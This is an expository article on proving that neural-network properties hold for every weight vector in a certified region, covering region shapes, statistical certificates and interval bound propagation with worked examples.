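# Certifying Neural Network Properties over Neighborhoods of Weights

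## What a guarantee over a region of weights says

Neural network verification uses mathematical proof, rather than testing, to establish how a trained network will behave. A verifier normally examines one trained network. Certification over a neighborhood of weights extends the proof to a region containing that network and every other network whose weights are close to its own in a stated sense. A developer with such a proof can continue training, and the proven property will still hold as long as the weights stay inside the region.

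A neural network's output f(x; θ) depends on its input x, such as an image, a passage of text turned into numbers or the state of a game, and on its weight vector θ, the list of numbers that training adjusts (here including the biases, the constants that each unit adds to its sum). θ stays fixed when the network is used, but training changes it. Fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished network on new data, starts at θ and ends at some other vector θ′. Ordinary fine-tuning does not ensure that f(x; θ′) resembles f(x; θ) on inputs that the new data do not contain.

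A specification is the property to be proved, written as a condition on the network's outputs for stated inputs. A classifier scores each possible answer and picks the highest, so the condition is often that the correct answer scores highest on a given image. This means the margin, which is the correct answer's score minus the highest score of any other answer, must be positive. For game-playing agents, Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026), in *SafeAdapt*, list every state in which at least one move is dangerous and require the agent's top-scoring move in each of those states to be safe. Such conditions are linear in the network's outputs, and Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks*, note that linear conditions cover most of the properties that verification researchers care about.

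A verifier is a program that tries to prove that a network meets a specification. It is sound if it never reports a false property as proven. A sound verifier may still fail to prove a true property, and many often do because they use conservative approximations. *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool with two stages. The first returns either "Proved" or "Unknown", and "Unknown" may mean only that the approximation was too coarse. A slower second stage then solves the problem exactly, which makes the tool complete as well as sound.

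### One network, many tested networks, every network in a region

Verification usually proves a property for one weight vector, and the proof no longer applies once a weight changes. *Certified Continual Learning for Neural Network Regression* (Pham and Sun, 2024) starts from the problem that retraining a verified network is likely to break its proven correctness.

Testing under random perturbation can be applied more widely than certification but gives a weaker guarantee. In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) shifted the weights of several open language models along random directions and ran benchmarks on them. Scores stayed the same up to a certain distance, beyond which the models lost their abilities. For Qwen2.5-7B on AdvBench, a safety benchmark, they concluded with 99% confidence that more than 90% of random directions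 leave the score intact at a noise scale of 0.01. This result doesn't cover every direction. When they used gradient-based search to look for the most damaging perturbation of equal length, a short move in that direction destroyed every capability they measured.

Fine-tuning does not move weights in a random direction. In experiments, the direction from Qwen2.5-7B to its developer's own fine-tuned version behaved much like a random one. But along the direction produced by one pass over Alpaca, a general instruction-following dataset, performance held over a narrower range and fell more steeply. Ten steps on AdvBench data made the safety score collapse while the other benchmark scores held up. Testing random directions therefore gives little assurance about a future update.

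A proof over a region closes that gap by covering every weight vector in a set T that contains θ. For a fixed list of inputs x₁, …, x_N the statement reads:

For every θ′ in T and every i from 1 to N, f(xᵢ; θ′) meets the specification for xᵢ.

For a whole set X of inputs, such as all images that differ from a given one by at most a small amount per pixel, it reads:

For every θ′ in T and every x in X, f(x; θ′) meets the specification.

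A guarantee for every input in a set X is much stronger than one for a fixed list of inputs, since X usually contains infinitely many points. *Towards Certificated Model Robustness Against Weight Perturbations* (Weng, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) uses the fixed-input version, with one unaltered image and weights that may move. Wicker and colleagues use the version for a set of inputs. A fixed list is enough when it contains every input that matters, as in the small grid worlds of *SafeAdapt*, which have finitely many dangerous states. A looser guarantee requires each θ′ in T to meet the specification only on average over the data, so two members of the region may fail on different inputs.

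To prove that every member of T produces a positive margin, it is enough to show that the smallest margin, the worst case, is positive. Weng and colleagues posed the problem as a minimization over the perturbed weights and looked for the largest region in which the minimum stays above zero.

### One neuron with two weights

For example, a single neuron computes f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ with trained weights w₁ = 2 and w₂ = −1. The specification requires a positive output on the input (1, 1). The output is 2 − 1 = 1, which proves the specification for this one weight vector.

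If each weight can move by up to 0.4 in either direction, the region is a box, meaning that each weight has its own lower and upper limit, here 1.6 to 2.4 for w₁ and −1.4 to −0.6 for w₂. Both inputs are positive, so the output is lowest when both weights are at their lower limits, where it equals 1.6 − 1.4 = 0.2. The property therefore holds for every network in the box. With a half-width of r (the distance a weight may move either way), the lowest output is 1 − 2r, so the property holds throughout the box exactly when r is below 0.5.

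Suppose fine-tuning moves the weights to (1.7, −1.3). Both are within their limits, so we know the output is positive without computing it (it is 0.4). If the weights instead end at (1.3, −1.2), the first weight is outside the box and the certificate no longer applies, but the output is 0.1 and the specification still holds. Every weight vector with w₁ + w₂ > 0 meets the specification. Wicker and colleagues call the set of all such vectors the maximal safe set, and any subset of it a safe set. Here the maximal safe set is an unbounded half-plane and the box is a small part of it, so leaving a certified region does not show that the specification has failed.

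Random testing can miss failures on the same neuron when the box is slightly too wide. At a half-width of 0.6, the lowest output is −0.2, so the guarantee is false. But the failing weight vectors fill only one corner, which is 1/72 of the box's area. A tester who draws 50 weight vectors at random from the box has about an even chance of seeing no failures.

As the number of weights grows, a random draw from the box is less likely to land near the worst corner, and that corner shifts the output further. If the neuron has 10,000 inputs, all equal to 1, and the same half-width r for each weight, the changes in uniformly drawn weights mostly cancel and typically shift the output by about 58r, while the worst corner shifts it by 10,000r. Chen and colleagues offer a similar explanation for the contrast they found in language models, that a space with very many dimensions can contain a severely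 damaging direction even though nearly all directions are harmless.

The region shrinks further when the guarantee must cover a set of inputs. Suppose x₁ and x₂ each range from 0.8 to 1.2 instead of being fixed at 1. The worst case now combines the least favorable weights with the least favorable inputs, 0.8 for x₁ and 1.2 for x₂, so the lowest output is 0.8(2 − r) − 1.2(1 + r) = 0.4 − 2r. The largest permissible half-width falls from 0.5 to 0.2. The box of half-width 0.4 is therefore safe for the single input but not for this set.

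### Why the guarantee outlives an update

The calculations above don't use the training data or the training algorithm. The updated network meets the specification if every weight vector in T does and the new weight vector is in T. Proving the first condition takes most of the computation, but it happens once, before any update. If T is a box, checking the second only requires comparing each new weight with its two limits.

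Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, build this independence into their definition. They call an update procedure safe if its result meets the specification for every possible new dataset, including one chosen by an adversary. Any procedure can be made safe by adding a projection step, which replaces a weight vector outside T with the nearest one inside. The original network must already meet the specification, because the new dataset could be empty and the update may then leave the weights unchanged. The guarantee covers only the old property, so a procedure that does nothing is safe by this definition even though it is useless for the new task.

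Other ways of protecting a property during updates either give no guarantee or give one that doesn't cover the network on its own. Elastic weight consolidation, a widely used method, adds a penalty for moving weights that mattered to earlier tasks, but Anisimov and colleagues point out that a strong enough reward on the new task can outweigh the penalty. Shielding, in which a filter overrides an agent's unsafe actions as they occur, can give a guarantee, but only for the agent with its filter. The agent underneath may have forgotten how to act safely.

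A newer line of work verifies changes to a network's weights without making any claim about its behavior. *Fine-Tuning Integrity for Modern Neural Networks* (2026) describes protocols that let a fine-tuner prove, without revealing the weights, that an update stayed within a permitted class. The class may limit the size of the change, its rank (roughly, how many independent directions it combines) or the number of weights it touches. A region certificate could give a behavioral reason to permit one class of updates and refuse another.

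Researchers who study language models use "safety region" differently, to mean the weights inside a network on which safe behavior supposedly depends. They hope to preserve that behavior by holding those weights fixed during fine-tuning. *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (2026) examined four methods of locating these weights and found that the weights they identify vary greatly from one dataset to another. A certified region avoids this problem because its proof depends only on bounds on the network's output, not on a theory of which weights produce a behavior.

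### Where the idea came from

Rounding and hardware faults first motivated this work. To run a network on a phone, engineers replace its precise weights with coarser ones, which is called quantization and moves every weight slightly. Attackers can also tamper with stored weights directly. With both problems in mind, Weng and colleagues calculated how far the weights can move before the answer on a given input might change, and used that radius to constrain the rounding. *Formalizing Generalization and Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations* (2021) derived worst-case bounds on the margin between pairs of classes when the weights in one layer, several chosen layers or all layers change.

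The bit-flip work of Zhang and colleagues is the latest form of the hardware question, and its regions are quite different. An attack alters only a few weights but can move them far from their original values. For example, flipping one bit of an 8-bit weight can turn 85 into −43. Their tool replaces each vulnerable weight with intervals that contain all the values an attack could produce, and tries to prove that no such attack breaks the property over a given set of inputs.

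The same problem arose in statistics with Bayesian neural networks, which have a probability distribution over weight vectors in place of a single θ. Wicker and colleagues showed that the chance that a network drawn from this distribution is safe equals the probability the distribution assigns to the maximal safe set. They could not compute that set, so they sampled weight vectors, built non-overlapping boxes around them, proved each box safe and added up the boxes' probabilities. The sum is a guaranteed lower bound on the chance of safety, and they obtained useful bounds for networks with millions of weights in a few minutes. *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Patane and colleagues, 2023) added sets of provably unsafe weights, which also give an upper bound.

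Continual learning, the study of networks that learn one task after another and tend to forget the earlier ones, brought these guarantees into training. *Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints* (Wołczyk, Piczak and colleagues, 2022) gives each task a box of weights inside the previous task's box. Interval arithmetic, which computes with lower and upper limits instead of single numbers, bounds the loss on the old task for all weights in its box, so later training cannot push the loss past that bound. This method looks for a valid box, while Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues look for the largest one, under the name "locally invariant domain". *SafeAdapt* applies their framework to agents that learn from rewards and uses the name "Rashomon set".

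Fine-tuning of large models gave these guarantees a more pressing use. In a 2023 experiment by Qi and colleagues, the rate of harmful responses from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo rose from 5.5% to 31.8% after one pass of fine-tuning on the Alpaca data, though no one intended harm. The usual remedy is to evaluate the model again after each update, which takes a lot of resources. A publisher can't do this when others fine-tune its model on data it never sees. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues suggest that a publisher could certify a region in advance and let others tune within it. They also point to guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration that allows pre-planned changes to medical devices containing machine learning, provided the manufacturer can show beforehand that the changes are safe.

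### Too small to use, too large to prove

If the original network meets the specification, the region that contains only θ can always be certified, but it permits no training. A box of half-width 0.01 around the two-weight neuron is nearly as easy to certify and leaves almost no room for training. A larger region is more useful for fine-tuning because it contains every network in the smaller one and may also contain one that is better for the new task.

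Enlarging the region runs into two obstacles. First, the guarantee may stop being true, as it does for the neuron at 0.5. The worst-case search of Chen and colleagues suggests that in large language models this happens while the region is still small. A region that extends equally far in every direction, and far enough to include the damaging weight changes they found, contains broken networks, so no sound verifier can certify it.

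The other obstacle is that a guarantee may be true but too hard to prove. Deciding whether even one network meets a specification over a set of inputs is NP-complete, so no known algorithm does it in reasonable time for every large network. Practical verifiers use approximate bounds instead, and Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds from interval arithmetic grow looser as networks get deeper and wider. The computed worst case eventually turns negative while the real one is still well above zero. A useful certificate needs a region wide enough to hold a worthwhile update and narrow enough for the property to be both true and provable throughout.

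## Choosing the property and the shape of the region

Before computing any bounds, a developer has to write the property as a condition a program can check, and has to choose a family of shapes for the region. Both choices limit how large the region can be. A stronger property holds for fewer weight vectors, and a shape that is easy to work with may leave out many of the weight vectors that satisfy the property.

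### Four kinds of property

The simplest specification is a positive margin on one input. With ten classes, this means nine linear inequalities on the network's outputs, one for each wrong class, and all nine must hold throughout the region. This specification suits a short list of inputs that the network must never misclassify.

Robustness over an input region requires a positive margin for every input in a set. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, proved that checking a property for all weights in a box and all inputs in a set is as hard as showing that a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has no real solution. Shrinking the box does not help in the worst case. Fixing the input does not help either, because Wurm's construction uses a single input. The difficulty comes from later layers, which multiply unknown activations by unknown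 weights. When the weights are constants, each product has only one unknown. Exact verifiers that rely on linear constraints therefore can't handle the problem by adding the weights as variables. The proof needs a weight that the network uses in two places, as convolutional layers do, and Wurm leaves open the complexity for boxes without such sharing.

A third kind of property is accuracy on a task, which tolerates some errors. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues define the score as one minus accuracy and require its average over the task's data to stay below a threshold. For hate-speech classifiers they use macro accuracy, the average of the accuracies on each class. If 5% of messages were hateful, a classifier that labels everything harmless would have 95% ordinary accuracy but only 50% macro accuracy.

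The fourth kind of property, from *SafeAdapt*, is that the agent's top-scoring action is safe in every listed state. Anisimov and colleagues label an action unsafe if it has any chance of leading directly to an unsafe state. The guarantee doesn't depend on how often the agent visits each state, so it needs no statistics. It requires a finite set of states, at least one safe action in each listed state, and an agent that always takes its top-scoring action.

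### Stand-ins for the search

Programs that enlarge a region use gradients, which measure how a small change in the region's limits would affect the property. Accuracy provides no useful gradient because it stays constant until some example flips from right to wrong, and then it jumps. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues instead search with soft accuracy, the average probability that the network gives to the correct class, because it changes smoothly.

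Soft accuracy can be higher than true accuracy. Suppose a two-class network gives the correct class a probability of 0.99 on six examples and 0.4 on the other four. Its soft accuracy is 75%, but it gets only 60% of the examples right. A region with a guaranteed soft accuracy of 75% could contain this network, so the guarantee would not establish 75% true accuracy. The search also takes noisy gradient steps and may stop at a region that slightly violates the constraint. For both reasons, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues compute the final certificate separately, using true accuracy.

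A certificate on a stand-in is valid when a proof connects it to the true property. Anisimov and colleagues have such a proof for their safety score, which is the total probability that the agent gives to the safe actions in a state. If a state has M safe actions, a score above M/(1+M) guarantees that the top action is safe. The proof takes two steps:

- The M safe actions share more than M/(1+M), so their average is above 1/(1+M), and at least one of them must be above 1/(1+M) as well.
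- The unsafe actions share less than 1 − M/(1+M) = 1/(1+M), so each of them is below 1/(1+M).

The most probable action is therefore safe. For a list of states, they use the largest M on the list, which makes the threshold stricter than necessary for states with fewer safe actions. No lower threshold would work for every state with M safe actions, because if those actions and one unsafe action each have probability 1/(1+M), the safe total is exactly M/(1+M) and the unsafe action ties for most probable.

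Exceeding the threshold is sufficient for safety but not necessary. The appendix of *SafeAdapt* gives a counterexample in which a state has one safe action with probability 0.25 and four unsafe actions with probability 0.1875 each. The score of 0.25 is below the threshold of 0.5 for M = 1, yet the top action is safe. The main text also states the converse, that a score at or below the threshold means the agent is unsafe. The counterexample disproves this, but the safety theorem doesn't rely on it. The assumption that the agent always takes its top action matters because an agent that sampled from the same probabilities would choose an unsafe action three times out of four.

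The gap depends partly on the temperature, a setting in the softmax function, which turns action scores into probabilities. Lowering the temperature concentrates probability on the top action without changing the ranking. If the probabilities in the counterexample come from a temperature of 1, lowering it to 0.2 gives the safe action a probability of about 0.51, which passes the threshold. But very low temperatures make the score behave like the original all-or-nothing condition and make the gradients less useful.

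Below the threshold, raising the score can even make the agent unsafe. For example, an agent might have two safe actions with probabilities 0.45 and 0.15 and one unsafe action with probability 0.40. The safe total is 0.60 and the most likely action is safe. Changing the probabilities to 0.38, 0.23 and 0.39 raises the safe total to 0.61 but makes the unsafe action the most likely. A search that only raised the score could therefore make a safe agent unsafe, so Anisimov and colleagues require the score to stay above the threshold throughout the region.

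### Shapes for the region

The region's shape must allow the developer to test whether a weight vector is inside, and the training program to bring a vector back when it leaves. The returned vector need not be the nearest point in the region. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues note that any approximate projection keeps the guarantee if its result lies inside.

| Shape | Membership test | Projection | Updates it excludes |
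|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform box | No weight has moved more than r | Clamp each weight to within r of its original value | Any that move even one weight further than r |
| Box with a width per weight | Each weight is between its own limits | Clamp each weight to its limits | Large moves in tightly limited weights, even if other weights compensate |
| Norm ball per layer | The length of each layer's change is at most γ | Shrink the layer's change to length γ | Small changes to many weights that add up to more than γ |
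| Zonotope | A linear program finds suitable coefficients | Solve a quadratic program, or clamp the coefficients of a nearby point | Changes that its generators can't produce |
| Low-rank subspace | The change combines only the chosen directions, within set limits | Remove the rest of the change, then clamp the coefficients | Every change outside the chosen directions |
| Head only | The rest of the network is identical and the head is in its own region | Restore the rest and project the head | Any change to the features that the head receives |

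Boxes are the most common choice because their intersections are easy to compute. A network that must preserve several tasks has to stay in the intersection of their regions, and *Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints* adopted boxes because finding the intersection of arbitrary shapes is NP-hard. The intersection of two boxes runs, for each weight, from the higher of the two lower limits to the lower of the two upper limits. A box can also have a different width for each weight, which lets a developer give unimportant weights more room than sensitive ones. Anisimov and colleagues center the box on the original weights, while Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues let it extend further on one side than on the other.

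A box cannot represent a relationship between weights. The earlier neuron, with weights (2, −1), must produce a positive output on the input (1, 1). Changing the weights to (5, −4) leaves the output at 1, because the two changes cancel. But any box that contains both (2, −1) and (5, −4) also contains (2, −4), where the output is −2, so no sound verifier can certify it.

A zonotope can include that update. It contains every point formed by adding to a center a fixed set of vectors, called generators, each multiplied by a coefficient between −1 and 1. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) uses zonotopes for sets of inputs, but the definition also applies to weights. A box is the special case in which each generator changes a single coordinate. For the neuron, suppose the center is (2, −1) and the generators are (3, −3) and (0.4, 0.4). The first generator doesn't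 affect the output, and the second changes it by at most 0.8, so the output never falls below 0.2. The box of half-width 0.4 has the same minimum output, but the zonotope also contains (5, −4).

To test whether (4, −3.4) belongs to this zonotope, we look for coefficients a and b such that 3a + 0.4b = 2 and −3a + 0.4b = −2.4. The solution is a ≈ 0.73 and b = −0.5, both within their limits, so the point is inside. A zonotope that extends in every direction needs at least as many generators as there are weights, so a dense set for a million weights would contain at least a trillion numbers. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues include zonotopes in their framework but work out the procedure for boxes.

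Norm balls come from research on ordinary fine-tuning. Gouk, Hospedales and Pontil (2020), in *Distance-Based Regularisation of Deep Networks for Fine-Tuning*, set a maximum distance γ for each layer and pulled the weights back after every update. If W⁰ is a layer's original weight matrix and Ŵ the updated one, the projection is:

W⁰ + (Ŵ − W⁰) / max(1, ‖Ŵ − W⁰‖/γ)

Here ‖Ŵ − W⁰‖ is the square root of the sum of squared changes. The formula leaves a change of length γ or less as it is and shrinks a longer one to length γ. In a layer of a million weights with γ = 1, one weight could move by 1 if the others did not change, but if all of them moved equally, each could move by only 0.001. They also tried limiting the total absolute change in each row of the matrix, which holds the weights entering one unit, and this usually worked better. Later methods adjusted the limits. *LARGO* (2025) describes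 one, the Trainable Projected Gradient Method, that maintains a separate radius for each layer. These methods aim to improve accuracy on new data, and none of them proves that the network keeps its old behavior.

Restricting weight changes to a low-rank subspace reduces the number of directions that a proof must cover. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common way to fine-tune language models, changes a large weight matrix by adding the product of two thin ones. When both thin matrices can vary, the possible changes don't form a subspace, since the sum of two rank-one changes can have rank two. Fixing one of the thin matrices makes them a subspace. For a rank-8 change to a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix, the developer would then certify limits on 8,000 coefficients instead of a million weights. The proof can ignore harmful changes outside the subspace, but the developer can't make useful changes there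 either. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues similarly freeze the weights that matter most and look for a region among the others.

The most extreme option is to freeze everything except the head. In their language-model experiments, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues train a single linear layer on embeddings, the lists of numbers a frozen model uses to represent texts. If h is the embedding of a fixed text and w the weights for one class, the exact minimum score over a box of half-width r around w is w·h − r(|h₁| + … + |hₙ|), where n is the number of entries in h. The head never multiplies two unknowns, so the difficulty that Wurm identified does not arise. The drawback is that the update cannot improve the embeddings, and the certificate no longer holds if anyone changes the frozen part.

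### From a sample to all future data

A proof about accuracy on 10,000 stored examples applies only to those examples. To extend it to future data from the same source, the developer needs a certification sample, which is held-out data used only to issue the final certificate. An example in this sample counts as a success only if the verifier proves that every network in the region classifies it correctly. Otherwise it counts as an error, even if every network does classify it correctly.

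Let q be the share of successes in a sample of N independent examples, and p the probability that the verifier would succeed on a new example. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of independent, bounded quantities is likely to stray from its expected value. With confidence 1 − β, it gives:

p ≥ q − √(ln(1/β) / (2N))

At 99% confidence, β is 0.01 and ln(1/β) is about 4.6, so the deduction is 1.5 percentage points for 10,000 examples and 4.8 for 1,000. If the verifier succeeds on 9,400 of 10,000 examples, the guarantee is that every network in the region has an accuracy of at least 92.5% on future data. The chance of drawing a sample for which this guarantee is false is at most 1%.

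The guarantee covers all the weights at once because the inequality applies to p, a single number for the whole region. Every network in the region correctly classifies each example on which the verifier succeeds, so its accuracy is at least p. The sampling error enters only once, even though the region may contain infinitely many networks. The guarantee would hold even if someone later fine-tuned the network on the certification sample, as long as the weights stayed inside the region.

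Counting this way can understate the accuracy. Suppose a region contained two networks, each wrong on a different 5% of examples. Both would have 95% accuracy, but only 90% of examples would count as successes. The gap may be wider in a large region, where many networks can fail on different examples.

Macro accuracy needs a larger deduction when one class is rare. If a sample of 1,000 messages contains only 100 hateful ones, those 100 determine half of the score. Hoeffding's inequality with these weights gives a deduction of 8.0 points instead of 4.8.

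The examples used to certify a region must not be used to shape it. A search enlarges the region until the property only just holds on the examples it uses, so the success rate on those examples reflects the search as well as the region. In an extreme case described by Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues, a region fitted to one held-out example could be very large, but its guarantee would be trivial. Using the certification sample to choose among finished regions creates a milder version of the same problem. In their language-model settings, the search runs for 700 steps and saves a region every 20, which can produce 35 candidates. If a developer certifies all 35 on one sample and wants all the certificates to hold together, ln(1/β) becomes ln(35/β), and the deduction for 10,000 examples rises from 1.5 to 2.0 percentage points.

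Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues state their bound differently. They estimate the average score of one updated weight vector on held-out data and allow a margin for sampling error. They first use Chebyshev's inequality, whose margin depends on the variance and can reach 5 points for 10,000 examples at 99% confidence, and then Hoeffding's inequality, which reduces the margin to the same 1.5 points as above. But this bound covers only the one vector that an update produced, so it doesn't by itself give the advance guarantee for every possible update. Their appendix provides a worst-case accuracy for each example over the whole region, and applying Hoeffding's inequality to that quantity gives the stronger result. Their text calls for a held-out set, but their pseudocode uses the same data set for training and the region search, so anyone who follows the pseudocode would need a fresh sample for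 the final certificate.

### Weight distance is not distance in behavior

All of these shapes measure how far weights move, which is an imperfect guide to how much the network's behavior changes. For example, a ReLU unit outputs its weighted sum if that is positive and zero otherwise, so multiplying its incoming weights and bias by 10 makes its output 10 times larger. Dividing its outgoing weights by 10 cancels this exactly, so the network computes the same function as before.

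A ReLU unit with one incoming weight of 0.5 and one outgoing weight of 0.5 contributes 0.25 on an input of 1. Multiplying the incoming weight by 10 and dividing the outgoing weight by 10 gives weights of 5 and 0.05, and the contribution is still 0.25. The new network meets every specification that the old one met, but one of its weights has moved by 4.5, which puts it outside any small box around the original. The factor could equally be a million. As Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Rescaling-Invariant Lipschitz Bound Based on Path-Metrics for Modern ReLU Network Parameterizations*, the ordinary distance between two networks that compute the same function can therefore be arbitrarily large.

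Rescaling also affects how large a box can be. In the original unit, a half-width of 0.1 keeps both weights between 0.4 and 0.6, so the contribution is at least 0.16. In the rescaled unit, the same half-width lets the outgoing weight fall to −0.05 while the incoming weight rises to 5.1, so the contribution can drop to about −0.26. A specification that requires a positive contribution therefore holds throughout the first box but fails in part of the second. Comparing the half-widths of two certificates can be misleading for this reason, even if the networks behave identically. Making the widths proportional to the weights avoids the problem here, since letting each weight vary by up to 20% gives a minimum contribution of 0.16 in both cases.

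Gonon and colleagues propose a distance that rescaling doesn't change. They multiply the weights along each path from input to output, then add up the absolute differences between the two networks' products. In the example, the product is 0.25 before and after rescaling, so the distance is zero. They prove that if no weight changes sign and no input value exceeds 1 in size, the total change in the outputs is at most this distance, so a correct answer stays correct if its margin is larger than the distance.

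This result is difficult to turn into a region for fine-tuning. The number of paths grows too quickly to list them, and the fast exact method, which takes two passes through the network, works when every path product in one network is at least as large in magnitude as the corresponding product in the other. Pruning satisfies that condition, but fine-tuning usually increases some weights and reduces others. The fast method then gives only a lower bound on the distance, and a sound certificate needs an upper bound. Gonon and colleagues derive an upper bound, but it includes a factor of the square of the network's width. Their theorem also excludes attention, which today's language models rely on.

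## Bounding a network's output with interval arithmetic

Certifying a box requires a lower limit on the margin that holds for every network inside it. Interval bound propagation (IBP) finds one by running the network forward with a lower and an upper limit in place of each number. *IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound* (2022) traces interval arithmetic to Sunaga in 1958 and its use on neural networks to two papers from 2018. Those papers let only the input vary, and Wicker and colleagues extended the method to weights that vary as well.

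### How limits pass through a layer

A layer multiplies its incoming values z by a weight matrix W, adds biases and applies an activation function such as ReLU. IBP can describe an interval by its center, which is the midpoint of the two limits, and its radius, which is half the distance between them. For a weight in a box, the radius is the half-width. If W has center W_μ and radius W_r, and z has center z_μ and radius z_r, every possible value of Wz lies within:

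W_μ z_μ ± (|W_μ| z_r + W_r |z_μ| + W_r z_r)

The bars stand for the absolute value of each entry. The first term in the parentheses is the uncertainty in the incoming values, scaled by the weights. The second comes from changes in the weights, and the third from the incoming values and the weights changing together. Rump (1999), in *Fast and Parallel Interval Arithmetic*, showed how to compute such products using only ordinary matrix multiplication, which computers do quickly. *Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks* (2022) also uses the same formula for the backward pass, which computes gradients.

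Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues bound a whole network by repeating a few steps at each layer:

1. Apply the formula to the weight limits and the incoming limits. A fixed input has radius zero, so in the first layer only the second term remains.
2. Add the lower limits of the biases to the lower limits of the result, and the upper limits to the upper.
3. Apply the activation function to each lower limit and each upper limit separately.
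4. Pass the new limits to the next layer.

The third step is valid only if the activation function never decreases, as with ReLU. SiLU, which is common in language models, falls to about −0.28 near an input of −1.28 and then rises. On the interval from −3 to 1, it is about −0.14 at the lower end and 0.73 at the upper end, so using only the ends would miss the minimum and make the bound unsound. *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks* solves this by splitting such functions into pieces that only rise or only fall.

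The last layer gives a lower and an upper limit for each class's score. To test the specification, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues form a worst-case output vector from the lower limit of the correct class and the upper limits of all the others. Suppose the correct class scores between 2.0 and 3.0, one wrong class scores between 0.5 and 1.8, and another scores between −1 and 1. The worst-case vector is (2.0, 1.8, 1). The correct class still scores highest, by 0.2, so every network in the box classifies this example correctly. Applying the softmax function to this vector gives the correct class a probability of about 0.46, which is a lower limit on soft accuracy for this example.

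The formula has four matrix products, one for the center and three for the radius, so bounding an example takes at most about four times as much computation as running the network on it. A certificate based on 10,000 examples therefore takes at most about as much as 40,000 ordinary evaluations, however many networks the box contains.

### A network with six weights

An example network has two inputs, two hidden ReLU units, one output and no biases. The input is (1, 2). The first hidden unit has weights (1, 0.5) and the second has weights (−0.5, 1), so their values are 1 + 1 = 2 and −0.5 + 2 = 1.5. The output weights are (1, −1), so the output is 2 − 1.5 = 0.5. The specification requires a positive output.

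Now let every weight move by up to ε in either direction. Each hidden unit can change by at most ε × 1 + ε × 2 = 3ε, so the first lies between 2 − 3ε and 2 + 3ε and the second between 1.5 − 3ε and 1.5 + 3ε. For small ε all these limits are positive, and ReLU leaves them as they are. The output is lowest when the first hidden unit and its output weight are both at their lower limits, while the second hidden unit is at its upper limit and its output weight is as negative as possible:

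(1 − ε)(2 − 3ε) − (1 + ε)(1.5 + 3ε) = 0.5 − 9.5ε

The ε² terms cancel. The lower limit is positive for every ε below 1/19 (about 0.053), so IBP certifies a positive output for those boxes.

As with the two-weight neuron, a network outside the certified box can still satisfy the specification. Suppose fine-tuning adds 0.08 to every weight, which takes the network outside the box. Its hidden units are 1.08 + 1.16 = 2.24 and −0.42 + 2.16 = 1.74, and its output is 1.08 × 2.24 − 0.92 × 1.74, or about 0.82. The specification therefore holds by a wider margin than before. Other networks in the box of half-width 0.08 do fail, since the lowest output in that box is 0.5 − 0.76 = −0.26.

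The bound of 0.5 − 9.5ε is exact. The network with hidden weights (1 − ε, 0.5 − ε) and (−0.5 + ε, 1 + ε) and output weights (1 − ε, −1 − ε), all within their limits, attains it. This is possible because the calculation uses each weight and each hidden unit only once, so they can all take their worst values at the same time. No sound method could therefore certify this network over a uniform box with ε greater than 1/19.

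### The price of the fast formula

On the same network, the center-and-radius formula falls slightly short of ε = 1/19. Its lower limit is 0.5 − 9.5ε − 6ε², which stays positive only up to about ε = 0.051. The 6ε² term appears because the formula centers each product's interval on the product of the two centers. The first hidden unit's product with its output weight ranges from (1 − ε)(2 − 3ε) to (1 + ε)(2 + 3ε), and the midpoint of that range is 2 + 3ε², not 2. Keeping the center at 2 makes the radius 3ε² larger, and the other product's radius grows by the same amount.

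Rump proved that the computed radius is at most 1.5 times the true one, for matrix products as well as products of single numbers. The excess is much smaller for narrow intervals. If one interval's radius is a fraction e of its center and the other's is a fraction f, the computed radius is at most 1 + ef/(e + f) times the true one. In the example with ε = 0.05, the fractions for the first product are 0.05 and 0.075, so the radius is 3% too large.

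The full factor of 1.5 occurs when both intervals have a lower limit of zero. Two numbers between 0 and 2 have a product between 0 and 4, but the formula gives −2 to 4. Intervals like these are common in networks, because ReLU raises every negative lower limit to zero, and a trained network may have many weights so close to zero that even a narrow box includes both signs. *Efficient implementation of interval matrix multiplication* presents an algorithm that lowers the worst-case factor to 1.18 but takes nine matrix products instead of four.

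Wicker and colleagues avoid the excess altogether by multiplying both limits of each weight by both limits of its incoming value and keeping the smallest and largest of the four products. After a ReLU layer, the incoming values can't be negative, so this needs only ordinary matrix products. The smallest product always uses the weight's lower limit, multiplied by the lower incoming limit if the weight limit is positive and by the upper one if it is negative. Putting the positive and negative lower weight limits in separate matrices therefore gives the exact lower limit in two matrix products, and two more give the upper limit.

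Rounding errors also matter, because a slightly wrong bound could make a false property look proven. Rump writes the radius as (|W_μ| + W_r) z_r + W_r |z_μ|, which needs only two products, and always rounds it up. He computes the center twice, once rounding down and once rounding up, which brings the total to four products. The resulting interval contains the true values despite the rounding.

### When a quantity appears twice

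IBP's larger errors come from treating repeated uses of the same quantity as if they were independent. Suppose a hidden unit h lies between 1 and 3 and feeds two outputs, h for the correct class and 0.5h for a wrong one. The wrong class's output then lies between 0.5 and 1.5. Subtracting the separate intervals puts the margin between 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 and 3 − 0.5 = 2.5, so the test fails. The true margin is h − 0.5h = 0.5h, which lies between 0.5 and 1.5 and is always positive. The false lower limit of −0.5 would require h to be 1 in one output and 3 in the other.

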